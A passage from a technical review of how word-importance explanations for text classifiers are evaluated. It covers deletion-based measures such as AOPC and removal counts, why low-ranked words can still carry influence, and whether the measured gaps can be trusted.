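The attention ranking scores each word by the weight the network gives its position when combining all positions into one vector. LIME runs the classifier on many altered copies of a text, fits a simple linear model to the results, and uses the coefficients as scores. The words that attention ranks as important matter hardly more than randomly chosen words, while those that LIME ranks as important matter six times as much.

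The gap depends on both the model and the attribution method. Samek and colleagues had made a similar point about images, where the area depends on the heatmap, the network and how regions are removed. In 2023 Zhan and colleagues blamed unfaithful attributions mostly on models rather than attribution methods. They could argue that the methods would agree on a better-behaved model, but a statement such as "BERT has a gap of 0.03" is still incomplete without the method used to rank the words.

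### Counting deletions until the label changes

None of the deletions in the example changed BERT's label. Removal counts measure how many words must be deleted before the label changes. IR# counts deletions of important words, starting with the most important. UR# counts deletions of unimportant words, starting with the least important.

In the 2022 paper, a small IR# is healthy because it means that a few important words decide the label. A large UR# is healthy because it means that the model can do without many unimportant ones. Zhan and colleagues expect IR# to be smaller than UR#, and treat a small or negative value of UR# − IR# as a sign of pathology. (One of their table captions gives the reverse rule, that a model is pathological when IR# is smaller. This must be a slip, since it contradicts their text and would condemn every model in the table.)

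The table gives both kinds of measure for the models that Zhan and colleagues (2023) trained without any special treatment. They ranked words by gradient length and averaged the results over five training runs. TextCNN is a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of neighbouring words. IMDB consists of film reviews, which are longer than the single sentences from Rotten Tomatoes.

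| Data | Model | AOPC comp. | AOPC suff. | AOPC difference | IR# | UR# | UR# − IR# |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | LSTM | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 26.59 | 28.74 | 2.15 |
| AG News | TextCNN | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 19.54 | 23.45 | 3.91 |
| AG News | BERT | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 27.74 | 34.72 | 6.98 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | LSTM | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 9.95 | 12.68 | 2.73 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | TextCNN | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 11.42 | 13.40 | 1.98 |
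| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 11.42 | 15.02 | 3.60 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 25.85 | 36.18 | 10.33 |
| IMDB | TextCNN | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 19.03 | 25.04 | 6.01 |
| IMDB | BERT | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 24.94 | 37.36 | 12.42 |

Every gap is positive, so the gradient ranking carries some information about all nine models. But the AOPC differences are small. For BERT on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the difference is 0.03 on a scale that runs almost to 1. As a rough illustration, suppose that every review has 20 words, and that BERT's confidence in the correct label either stays at its average of 0.97 or drops to zero. An AOPC comprehensiveness of 0.06 would then mean that the confidence dropped to zero on about 7% of the reviews shortened by removing the highest-ranked words first, and a sufficiency of 0.03 would mean that it did so on about 3.5% of those shortened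 by removing the lowest-ranked words first.

Removal counts are harder to compare between datasets because they depend on the length of the text. An IR# of 25 is impossible in a 20-word review. In 2022 Zhan and colleagues cut every text off at 64 tokens, and 25 removals are a smaller share of a 64-token text than of a 30-token one. Dividing by the number of words would help. Chan and colleagues do this with DFFOT, the fraction of words that must be deleted, starting with the highest-ranked, before the label changes.

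UR# has no natural value when the label never changes as words are deleted. In one example from the 2022 paper, Zhan and colleagues shorten the review "a work of astonishing delicacy and force" from the bottom of the ranking until only "astonishing" is left, and a model may still predict "positive" at that point. Chan and colleagues set the fraction to 1 in such cases. They also point out that the count then depends on the model's bias. If a classifier happens to label an empty text as positive, deletion may never change the label of a positive review, however good the ranking is.

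The counts are not very stable either. The 2022 and 2023 papers come from the same group, and both test an ordinary TextCNN and BERT on AG News. UR# − IR# for the TextCNN is 0.02 in 2022 and 3.91 in 2023. For BERT it is 1.56 and 6.98. The TextCNN had a somewhat different design in 2023, and the two papers define the gradient score a little differently, which may explain the changes. But the changes are as large as many differences that researchers might want to attribute to a new method. The 2023 paper also reports exactly the same IR# for BERT and the TextCNN on Rotten Tomatoes, whereas the 2022 paper reports 15.18 for BERT. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error.

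### Changes in the ranking itself

Zhan and colleagues added another pair of measures in 2022, which track how much the ranking of the other words moves after a deletion. They call it saliency variance:

$$\text{Var}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(d_i-d'_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of words, $d_i$ is the index of the $i$-th most important word in the original text, and $d'_i$ is the index of the $i$-th most important word after one deletion. I-Var is the value after deleting an important word, and U-Var is the value after deleting an unimportant one. Zhan and colleagues consider it reasonable for I-Var to be larger, because deleting an important word should change the ranking of the remaining words more.

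Read literally, the formula produces some of that result by itself. Take a text of four words whose positions, from most to least important, are 2, 4, 1 and 3. Suppose that a deletion never changes the order of the remaining words. Deleting the least important word leaves 2, 4 and 1, which match the first three entries of the original list, so U-Var is zero. Deleting the most important word leaves 4, 1 and 3. Every remaining word has moved up a place, and the formula compares 4 with 2, 1 with 4, and 3 with 1:

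$$\text{I-Var}=\frac{(2-4)^2+(4-1)^2+(1-3)^2}{3}=\frac{17}{3}\approx 5.7$$

The remaining words stay in the same order in both cases, yet I-Var is well above U-Var. A fairer version of the measure would leave the deleted word out of both lists before comparing them.

Even with this advantage, ordinary models do not always meet the standard. Zhan and colleagues tested four kinds of model on three datasets. The fourth model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. I-Var was lower than U-Var in three of the twelve cases: TextCNN on IMDB (51.03 against 55.77), BERT on Rotten Tomatoes (10.94 against 11.77) and BERT on IMDB (47.24 against 47.37). The squared distances also grow with text length, so the values for the short Rotten Tomatoes reviews are much lower for every model. The 2023 paper does not use these measures.

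### When the measures disagree

In the table of ordinary models, BERT has the smallest AOPC difference but the largest difference in removal counts on all three datasets. On IMDB, the two measures rank the three models in opposite order. Which model best separates important from unimportant words therefore depends on the measure, and either choice is defensible.

The AOPC covers only the deletion of the first 40% of a text's words, while the removal counts include every deletion until the label changes. In a 20-word review, the AOPC stops after eight deletions, but BERT's label changes only after more than eleven on average, starting with the most important words. Many of BERT's sudden collapses in confidence therefore come too late to affect the AOPC. The LSTM and the TextCNN are less confident initially (0.85 and 0.83 on these reviews, against BERT's 0.97), and a gradual decline in their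 confidence would affect the AOPC from the first deletion.

The two measures disagree most about an LSTM that Zhan and colleagues trained on IMDB with an objective from Feng and colleagues, which rewards uncertainty on shortened texts. Its AOPC comprehensiveness is −0.04 and its AOPC sufficiency is 0.01, for a difference of −0.05. By this measure, its important words matter less than its unimportant ones. But its IR# is 27.63 and its UR# is 34.76, for a difference of +7.13, which suggests the opposite. On average, deleting the top-ranked words initially raises the model's confidence in the correct label, but continuing the deletion changes the predicted label sooner than deleting from the bottom does.

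At least two things could make confidence rise. Some of the words deleted as important may be evidence against the correct label, because these gradient scores have no sign. The LSTM also misclassifies about 24% of the reviews. If those reviews entered the average, deleting the words that led to a wrong prediction would raise confidence in the correct label and count as negative comprehensiveness, even though the ranking had correctly identified those words. Measuring confidence in the predicted label, as *ERASER* does, avoids this second problem. A very confident model has less room for such rises. BERT's average confidence on IMDB is 0.99, so its average comprehensiveness could not fall below −0.01.

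Chan and colleagues found a similar conflict between measures for a single sentence, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They compared four rankings of its words for one convolutional network. DFFOT placed LIME first and leave-one-out last, while original sufficiency reversed those two positions.

To find out which measures to trust, they tested how often each gave a real ranking a better score than a random one. For each model and dataset, they drew 8,000 pairs, each with one ranking from an attribution method and one made of random numbers. They call the share of pairs in which the real ranking got the better score diagnosticity. The table shows the average over three datasets, in per cent.

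| Measure | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Original sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| DFFOT (fraction deleted before the label changes) | 67.6 | 64.0 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1 | 10.5 |

The last row is low because deleting one word seldom changes the label. Most pairs therefore end in a tie, which does not count as preferring the real ranking. DFFOT does much better, but worse than the measures based on confidence. It is also slow, averaging 79 model runs per IMDB review, compared with five for comprehensiveness.

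This is some reason to give the AOPC more weight than the removal counts when they conflict, but it isn't decisive. The test assumes that a real attribution is more faithful than a random one, which is likely but not certain for any particular text. It covers the original version of sufficiency, so the result may not carry over to gentle deletions from the bottom. Chan and colleagues also didn't test UR# or either of the two differences. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) discusses a further weakness of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which is that both rely on broken sentences unlike the training data.

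### Is a high UR# good or bad?

The 2022 and 2023 papers both trace the removal counts to Feng and colleagues but reverse the meaning of one of them. Feng and colleagues see a problem when input reduction can delete so many low-ranked words that only a very short remnant is left, and they count it as an improvement when further training lengthens the average SQuAD remnant from 2.27 to 4.97 words. For Zhan and colleagues, if many low-ranked words can be deleted, those words have little influence, as their low rank implies. The same model would then have a high UR#, which would count in its favor.

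Both readings make sense because they answer different questions. UR# is evidence about the ranking, and it should be high if the bottom-ranked words really do not matter. The remnant is evidence about the model's confidence, and a model that remains sure of its answer when given only "did" is overconfident however accurate the ranking is. UR# can be high whether or not the remnant makes sense, so someone has to read the remnant. "Astonishing" is a good reason to call a review positive. The case is less clear for "memorable bottom", which is what remains after Zhan and colleagues shorten a review of a film "full of memorable performances from top to bottom".

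A low IR# is less controversial, since neither group would object to a model that changes its label soon after losing its most important words. But UR# − IR# is ambiguous for the same reason as UR#. A model can increase the difference by keeping its label on ever shorter fragments, which Feng and colleagues would consider a change for the worse.

The procedures also differ in when they rank the words. Input reduction ranks them again after every deletion, and the examples in Zhan and colleagues' 2022 paper suggest that they did the same. In the seven-word review about astonishing delicacy, "delicacy" is the third word removed when they delete the most important words first and the second removed when they delete the least important first. With a single ranking, the third word from the top would be the fifth from the bottom. In 2023 they describe computing the scores once and deleting words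 in that order, as a deliberate departure from input reduction. But the caption of the example about the greatest movies refers to the most and least important words in the sentence at the current step, which suggests a new ranking each time. It is therefore unclear which procedure produced the 2023 removal counts.

Ranking the words again after each deletion, rather than only once, probably affects the size of the gap. It protects a word that has become important because others are gone, so one can delete more words from the bottom of the ranking before the label changes. When one deletes from the top, ranking again finds the words that matter most in the remaining text, so the label should change sooner. Both effects would widen the gap if the new scores are accurate. A single ranking is the better test of a heatmap, because a user sees only the scores for the full text, but ranking again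 is better for finding out how little text a model needs. Feng and colleagues also used beam search, so one can't convert their remnant lengths directly into a UR#.

### What to report with a gap

A paper that reports a gap should give enough detail for another researcher to recompute it. This includes the attribution method, whether its scores are signed, whether the ranking was fixed or recomputed after each deletion, whether confidence refers to the predicted or the correct label, the cut-off, the divisor and the length of the texts. The paper should also report both falls in confidence alongside their difference, because models with the same gap can differ in how much they rely on unimportant words. For the LSTM on IMDB, confidence falls by 0.05 when important words are deleted and by 0.01 when unimportant words are deleted, a gap of 0.04. The TextCNN on Rotten Tomatoes has the same gap,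 but its falls are 0.08 and 0.04.

A careful statement of the result for BERT on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews would first explain that words were ranked by the length of the gradient for the correct label, and that up to 40% of each review was deleted. Confidence in that label fell by an average of 0.06 when the highest-ranked words were deleted and 0.03 when the lowest-ranked words were deleted, over five training runs and with a divisor of $K+1$. The statement would also give the spread between runs and the share of reviews whose predicted label changed, since an average of 0.06 could come from a few large drops or many small ones. If it included the removal counts of 11.42 and 15.02, it would also give the number of reviews whose predicted label never changed and the count assigned to them, and show what was left of some reviews for people to read.

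## Why do low-ranked words carry influence?

A small gap in effect between important and unimportant words can come from the classifier, if it responds badly to damaged text, or from the attribution scores, if they misdescribe a classifier that responds sensibly. Researchers have proposed causes of both kinds. Some explain why the top-ranked words have so little effect, or why a model stays confident on a meaningless remnant of the text, but not why a bottom-ranked word has any effect.

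### Training that rewards certainty

Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence, which they trace to the way classifiers learn. Standard training, known as maximum likelihood, minimises the loss $-\log f(y\mid x)$ over the training texts, where $y$ is the correct label. With two classes, confidence depends only on the margin $m$, which is the raw score of the correct class minus the raw score of the other:

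$$f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Increasing the margin from 4 to 8 raises the confidence from 0.982 to 0.9997 and lowers the loss from 0.018 to 0.0003. The loss never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it a little by widening the margin on texts the model already classifies correctly.

When the margin is wide, even words that contribute much to it can have little effect on confidence. Suppose a review has a margin of 8, to which the top-ranked words contribute 4 and the bottom-ranked words 1. Deleting the top-ranked words lowers confidence from 0.9997 to 0.982, and deleting the bottom-ranked words lowers it to 0.999. The resulting confidences differ by less than 0.02, although the top-ranked words contribute four times as much to the margin. BERT's average confidence of 0.97 or more suggests that many of its predictions lie in this range, where confidence changes little with the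 margin. At lower margins, confidence falls steeply, reaching 0.018 at a margin of −4, which may be why BERT's confidence on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews tended to stay near 1 or drop to nearly 0. Measuring influence as a fall in confidence instead of a fall in the margin could therefore explain part of the small gap between top-ranked and bottom-ranked words.

Training also uses only complete texts, so a model never learns to give fragments low confidence. Feng and colleagues compare their remnants to "rubbish examples" in image classification, such as pure noise that a network confidently assigns to a class. The remnants are more worrying in one respect, because a remnant may be only one deletion away from a sensible question.

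Feng and colleagues tested one version of this explanation, in which the remnants come from overfitting late in training. Earlier research had found that, at that stage, networks reduce the loss by becoming more certain without becoming more accurate on new data. If this overfitting were the cause, a model from early in training should need more words to keep its prediction. They saved their SQuAD model after every pass through the training data and ran input reduction on each copy. The early copies gave similar results, so late overfitting can't be the whole cause.

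Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, also leaves the problem in place. It divides all raw scores by a constant $T$, chosen so that average confidence on held-out data matches accuracy. This lowers confidence on sensible and meaningless texts alike, and Feng and colleagues point out that it does not correct individual inputs. With two classes, input reduction would still delete the same words and stop at the same point, because dividing every margin by the same positive number changes neither the order in which leave-one-out ranks the words nor the predicted label.

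Overconfidence is a fault in the model that explains why some top-ranked words have little effect and why the model stays confident on the remnants. It doesn't explain why some low-ranked words have a large effect, because a model that was certain about everything would give every word little influence, including the low-ranked ones.

### Better-calibrated models and shared remnants

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. If poor calibration causes the meaningless remnants, the remnants should be longer and more sensible for better-calibrated models. *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and DuBois, 2020) tested this with BERT and XLNet, language models that both learned from large amounts of general text before being trained on a task.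 Earlier studies had found such models to be better calibrated than older ones, including on unfamiliar data. Longpre and colleagues trained the two models on six question-answering datasets and shortened only the questions, as in the original SQuAD experiment.

The remnants were barely longer than in the 2018 experiment. SQuAD questions shrank from an average of 11.5 words to 2.3 for BERT and 2.7 for XLNet, compared with 2.0 for DrQA, the older LSTM-based model from that experiment. On the other five datasets, the averages for BERT and XLNet ranged from 1.1 to 2.6 words. People gave exactly the right answer to 32% of BERT's SQuAD remnants, almost the same share as for DrQA's. They did so for 82% of the full questions and 17% of random remnants of the same length.

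BERT was also more confident on the remaining words than on the full question in 85% of SQuAD cases. This is partly due to the search, because at each step Longpre and colleagues deleted the word whose removal left confidence highest. But if a model's confidence reflected its uncertainty well, the search should find few such fragments.

Longpre and colleagues found no evidence that poor calibration or a lack of general training was the cause. Their conclusion about general training seems right, but the one about calibration is less clear, because the 85% figure is itself a case of high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Their results fit a narrower explanation, in which good calibration on complete questions doesn't carry over to fragments.

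Longpre and colleagues also tested whether the remnants come from spurious cues in the training data. Such cues should differ between datasets, so models trained on different datasets should have different remnants. To compare two remnants, they divided the number of words the remnants share by the number of distinct words across both. For example, "who defeat" and "who the" share one of three distinct words, so their overlap is one third.

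| SQuAD remnants compared | Overlap, % | Random baseline, % |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, different random seeds | 57.1 | 13.8 |
| BERT and XLNet | 29.8 | 13.8 |
| BERT trained on SQuAD and on another dataset (average of five) | 35.0 | 12.8 |

The remnants are therefore not random or specific to one dataset, though the overlap is weaker on other datasets. On SearchQA, a dataset of quiz-show clues, the overlap averaged 16.0% for BERT against a baseline of 11.6%. For XLNet trained on SQuAD, the overlap on SearchQA was below the baseline.

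A model can also use remnants made with a different model. BERT trained on news questions had an F1 score of 78.2 on full SQuAD questions, 61.3 on remnants produced by a model trained on SQuAD, and 22.8 on random remnants. Over all pairs of datasets, the remnants closed 46.6% of the gap between scores on random remnants and scores on full questions. Longpre and colleagues describe this as performing nearly as well as on full inputs, which is too strong because the remnants closed less than half the gap.

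They suggest that the remnants may contain real signals that people cannot interpret. Consistent with this, penalising confidence on remnants during training did not improve accuracy on other datasets. But testing on other datasets rules out only signals peculiar to one dataset. All six datasets consist of English questions whose answer is a passage in the accompanying text, so the same shortcut could work on all of them. "Who", "how" and "when" are among the most common words in the SQuAD remnants. "Who" legitimately indicates that the answer is a person, but it is also enough to find the answer whenever the text mentions only one person, and a model could learn this shortcut from any of the six datasets.

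Longpre and colleagues also report that 40% of SQuAD remnants were empty, which would mean that the paragraph alone determined the answer in those cases. This result is hard to interpret because an empty remnant is identical to its random counterpart. The two kinds of remnant should therefore have matched exactly at least 40% of the time, but the reported rate for BERT is 0.9%. Perhaps the comparison left out the empty remnants.

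The evidence for dataset cues is stronger for SNLI, where two networks agreed on most of the remnants, so the explanation may hold for one task but not another. Neither experiment used film reviews. Cues help explain why a remnant can be enough, but they don't by themselves explain why low-ranked words have influence.

### What happens to the sentence vector

Zhan and colleagues looked for the cause in $r(x)$, the vector that the network computes for the whole sentence one step before the output. In 2022 they described "representation collapse", in which the vectors for the original text, the text without its important words, and the text without its unimportant words all lie close together. In 2023 they claimed more specifically that the vector stays too close to the original when the important words are removed, and sometimes moves too far from it when the unimportant words are removed.

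The first part would certainly account for steady confidence, because the classifier computes confidence from this vector. With two classes, a deletion that turns $x$ into $x'$ changes the margin by

$$m(x)-m(x')=(w_y-w_{\text{other}})^\top\big(r(x)-r(x')\big)$$

If the two vectors are the same, so is the confidence, but different vectors can also give the same confidence because only movement in the direction of $w_y-w_{\text{other}}$ affects the margin. Distance alone is therefore a poor measure of influence. Suppose this direction is $(2,0)$ and the original sentence is at $(3,0)$, which gives a margin of 6. A fragment at $(3,5)$ is 5 away from the original, but its margin is still 6. A fragment at $(1,0)$ is only 2 away, but its margin is 2, and the confidence drops from 0.998 to 0.881.

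Zhan and colleagues accounted for direction by adding a reference point for each review. They changed a few words of the review until BERT's prediction flipped, and used the vector of the altered review to mark the region near the decision boundary. BERT's confidence should fall as a fragment's vector moves towards this point. The researchers then plotted the vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a standard method for visualising high-dimensional data. Their comparison of the two shortened Gosling reviews comes from such a plot.

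### Reading distances off a t-SNE plot

A t-SNE plot is weak evidence for claims about distance. As *t-viSNE (2020)* notes, the method aims to preserve neighbourhoods, not distances. It first converts the distances $d_{ij}$ between data points into affinities, which express how likely point $i$ is to have point $j$ as a neighbour:

$$p_{j\mid i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

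Here $\sigma_i$ sets the size of the neighbourhood around point $i$. The method then arranges points on the plane so that their affinities resemble these.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows how much information this conversion can lose. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. This factor cancels, so the affinities and the possible plots stay the same. Suppose that a fragment is at a distance of 1 from the original review and 2 from the altered one. Adding 100 to all squared distances changes these distances to 10.05 and 10.20. The same plot fits both sets of distances, even though the altered review is twice as far from the fragment as the original in the first set and almost equally far in the second.

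They prove that a plot with well-separated clusters can come from data in which the clusters are barely separated. Almost identical datasets can also produce very different plots. In one demonstration, they started with 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by about 1%, and got strikingly different plots. They also prove that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, which is what someone would want to see if a fragment had drifted a long way.

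Earlier proofs show that t-SNE displays compact, well-separated clusters when the data contain them. A plot can also suggest which sentences are neighbours, but it can't establish how close "too close" is. Zhan and colleagues also show few sentences. The 2022 paper has one review in the main text and eight more in the appendix, which they describe as randomly picked, and the 2023 paper shows nine.

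Zhan and colleagues provide better evidence by computing distances between BERT's actual vectors over whole test sets, without t-SNE. After they deleted important words, most vectors remained close to the original, though the largest distances increased. This supports the first part of their claim. Deleting unimportant words generally changed the distances less, as one would hope. But some reviews moved far after losing a single unimportant word, with distances above 10 on Rotten Tomatoes. We can't tell how large a distance of 10 is, because they don't compare it with the distance between unrelated reviews or from a review to the decision boundary.

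This explanation places the fault in the model, but the vector determines the confidence so directly that describing the vector's position does little more than restate the finding. It doesn't explain why the vector stays in place when "amazing" is removed. The explanation is useful mainly because training can adjust the vector's position.

### Two words of praise

Low-ranked words can also have influence in a classifier with no fault at all. Consider the review "Brilliant, moving film" and a classifier that needs only one word of praise to call a review positive. Suppose that it gives these confidences:

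| Text | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|
| Brilliant, moving film | 0.99 |
| Moving film | 0.99 |
| Brilliant film | 0.99 |
| Brilliant, moving | 0.98 |
| Film | 0.10 |

Leave-one-out gives "brilliant" and "moving" each a score of 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, while "film" scores 0.01 and ranks first. Deleting the top-ranked word hardly changes the confidence, but deleting the two lowest-ranked words lowers it by 0.89 and flips the label. A removal test would indicate severe dependence on unimportant words, even though the classifier responds as a sensible reader would. The fault is in the score, which measures only the effect of deleting one word while all the others remain.

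Ranking the words again after each deletion avoids this mistake. Once "brilliant" is gone, deleting "moving" lowers the score by 0.89, so it moves to the top of the ranking. Averaging each praise word's effect over every order in which the two can be added also avoids the mistake, and gives each word 0.445.

Redundancy of this kind can arise even when a network only adds up the evidence from each word. Suppose that the margin starts at −2 and each word of praise adds 6. With two such words, the margin is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995. With one, the margin is 4 and the confidence is 0.982, and with none, they are −2 and 0.119. Leave-one-out therefore scores each word at only 0.018, although deleting both lowers the confidence by 0.881. The two words contribute equally and independently to the margin, but the softmax function makes either one look dispensable. Wide margins thus make one-word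 scores less informative and also make the model overconfident, so the two explanations overlap more than they appear to.

One can measure how much two words depend on each other by checking how the score of one changes when the other is gone. If $x_{-ij}$ is the text without words $i$ and $j$, the change in the score of word $j$ is

$$g(x_j\mid x)-g(x_j\mid x_{-i})=f(x)-f(x_{-i})-f(x_{-j})+f(x_{-ij})$$

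where $f$ is the confidence in the original label. For the two words of praise it is 0.99 − 0.99 − 0.99 + 0.10 = −0.89. If the value were zero for every pair and every context, the order of deletion would not matter and one-word scores would add up correctly. A heatmap of single words has no place to display this number.

### When the heatmap shifts

Feng and colleagues describe the same problem for gradients. They call a change in the output after a small change in the input first-order sensitivity, and a change in the explanation second-order sensitivity. If deleting a word moves the input by $\delta$ in the space of embeddings, the new gradient is roughly

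$$\nabla f(x+\delta)\approx\nabla f(x)+H(x)\,\delta$$

The matrix $H(x)$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the slopes change. Deleting a word changes the output by about $\nabla f(x)^\top\delta$ and the gradient by about $H(x)\,\delta$. The first can be tiny while the second is large, in which case the deletion barely affects the prediction but alters the scores of all the other words. This is how "advertisement" could drop from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Feng and colleagues infer this from the shifting heatmaps and do not measure the second derivatives. The formulas are also only a rough guide to a change as large as a deletion.

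To find out how common such shifts are, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *PARSE*, took 500 random texts from each of two datasets, one of Rotten Tomatoes reviews and one of much longer Yelp reviews of businesses. They scored the words in each text by replacing them one at a time with a placeholder for an unknown word. They then deleted only the lowest-scoring word and scored the rest again. A word counts as unstable if a different word takes its place in the new ranking.

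| Data | Model | Words per text | Unstable words, % | Average run of unstable places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | LSTM | 18.3 | 44.6 | 3.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | TextCNN | 18.7 | 44.1 | 3.6 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | 18.4 | 47.8 | 3.7 |
| Yelp | LSTM | 128.4 | 75.3 | 8.9 |
| Yelp | TextCNN | 133.3 | 63.0 | 9.6 |
| Yelp | DistilBERT | 135.9 | 78.9 | 12.5 |

On average, 45.5% of the words on Rotten Tomatoes and 72.4% on Yelp were unstable. These figures can overstate how much the ranking changes, because one word's move can make many others unstable. Suppose six words rank A, B, C, D, E, F, and deleting F moves A to the end, giving B, C, D, E, A. All five remaining words count as unstable, although B, C, D and E are still in the same order.

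The last column suggests that most of the movement is small. Unstable places come in short runs, so Zhan and colleagues conclude that words mainly swap with others of similar importance. Short runs do not quite prove this, because a swap between second and ninth place would produce two runs of length one. But many words in a long review probably have scores close to zero, and a very small change can reorder them. That would also explain why Yelp has more unstable words. Zhan and colleagues suggest that overconfidence probably causes the instability, but their test does not distinguish the effect of overconfidence from that of nearly tied scores.

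The result is reason to distrust the exact order of words in the middle and lower part of a ranking, but it doesn't show that the most and least important words often swap places. The "advertisement" case would be much more serious if it were typical. Finding out whether it is would require knowing how far words move and how much their scores change.

### Evidence that is not in the text

A classifier can also base a decision on a missing word. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to distinguish two classes of ten-word sentences. Every sentence in the first class contained the name "John". Sentences in the second class had a random word in its place, so only the absence of "John" identified them. Models can learn this task perfectly.

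They trained many copies of the model that differed only in their random seeds, and scored the words with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the input words. For each sentence, they then correlated one copy's scores with the average scores from the others. The agreement was close to perfect for sentences with "John", but the correlation was only about 0.7 for the other class, where the average scores were also more even across words. The highest scores in that class tended to fall on words at the start and end of the sentence and around the replaced word, although none of these words identified the class.

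Loncour and colleagues did not delete words, but if a classifier looks only for "John", deleting words from a sentence without "John" cannot affect the prediction. A removal test would therefore find no gap in influence between the most and least important words. Only an insertion test would reveal why, because adding "John" flips the label. The problem is again the score, which must divide the credit among words that are present.

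Something similar could happen with a filter that labels comments as acceptable unless they contain an insult. An acceptable comment cut down to the single word "did" still contains no insult, so high confidence would be justified. This reasoning applies to a sentiment classifier only if one label serves as its default. Loncour and colleagues also found that the stability of explanations differed between two classes of French press articles, news and opinion, but this does not show that either class depended on the absence of particular words.

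### Separating the model from the score

Zhan and colleagues argue that the model is mostly to blame, which is convincing for the meaningless remnants. If people read a fragment and cannot classify it, the model's confidence is unjustified no matter how the words were selected, unless one of the labels is a default. The natural explanation for these cases is overconfidence, perhaps together with cues in the data.

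The case that the model is the main cause is weaker for the small gap. If it were, changing the ranking method should make little difference, but on the FEVER task LIME picked out far more influential words than attention did for the same classifier, so attention's ranking evidently caused much of the shortfall. And when a low-ranked word has a large effect only after other words are removed, the model need not be at fault, as the example of the two words of praise shows.

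In a short text, a researcher can test whether the ranking is at fault by deleting words regardless of their rank. A 20-word review contains only 190 pairs of words, so the researcher could delete each pair in turn and record the largest fall in confidence. If deleting one pair flips the label but deleting the two highest-ranked words doesn't, the scores don't reflect something the model depends on. If no pair has much effect, someone has to read the shortened reviews, because the remaining words may still justify the prediction.

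## Can the measured gap be trusted?

Even with a good ranking, a fall in confidence may not reflect how much the deleted words contributed to the prediction. A gap computed from comprehensiveness and sufficiency also depends on how the model reacts to damaged text, how confident it was at the start and how many words it uses. A developer can deliberately raise the scores too. Both measures remain in common use, and *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes them as widely recognised to be "reliable and effective".

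### Missing evidence or unfamiliar text

Deleting words can lower a model's confidence by removing evidence, but also by making the text unfamiliar to the model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be in an image classifier. Their network classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of each photograph therefore held most of the necessary information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

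Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They remove the top-ranked parts from every training and test example, train a new model from scratch, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removals. If the ranking is good, removing the top-ranked parts should lower accuracy more than removing random ones.

They also tried the test on artificial data with sixteen features, only four of which were related to the label. They deliberately ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the twelve unrelated ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those twelve, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all twelve were gone. They conclude that retraining exposes a bad ranking that would look good if features were deleted without retraining.

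The formula behind their data allows another explanation. The same random noise affects all sixteen features, so a model can use the twelve unrelated ones to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. Deleting the twelve removes something this model relies on, but a retrained model can cancel the noise by comparing the four remaining features. Retraining therefore measures whether the data still contain information about the label, rather than how one particular model responds to ordinary deletion.

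Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) similarly argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when a single trained model's confidence falls after words are removed, the removal is unambiguously the cause. Training on texts with words removed might change the response, but it would also produce a different model.

They still object to testing on unfamiliar text, because people expect importance scores to show what a model has learned from data. A model's response to unfamiliar text also depends on things like its random starting weights. Suppose BERT learns to classify single words, and someone then scores each word by replacing it with a mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. Every score compares BERT's output for the word with its output for the placeholder, but nothing in the training data determined the output for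 the placeholder.

The AOPC difference partly corrects for the oddity of text with missing words, because it compares two texts that have lost the same number of words. Suppose that losing the important words alone lowers confidence by 0.05, losing the unimportant ones alone doesn't change it, and the oddity of the remaining text lowers it by another 0.02 in both cases. The gap is then 0.07 − 0.02 = 0.05, which matches the difference in what the words contribute. But deleting words like "of" and "the" may damage the grammar more than deleting an adjective does. If oddity lowers confidence by 0.01 when the important words are deleted and by 0.04 when the unimportant ones are, the gap shrinks to 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02, although the words contribute as much as before.

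### Plausible replacements

Replacing a word with another that fits the sentence avoids broken grammar. *Double Trouble* examines one such method, input marginalisation, which uses BERT to generate candidate words for a position in the text. The method averages the classifier's confidence over these candidates, weighted by each one's probability under BERT, and compares the result with the original confidence.

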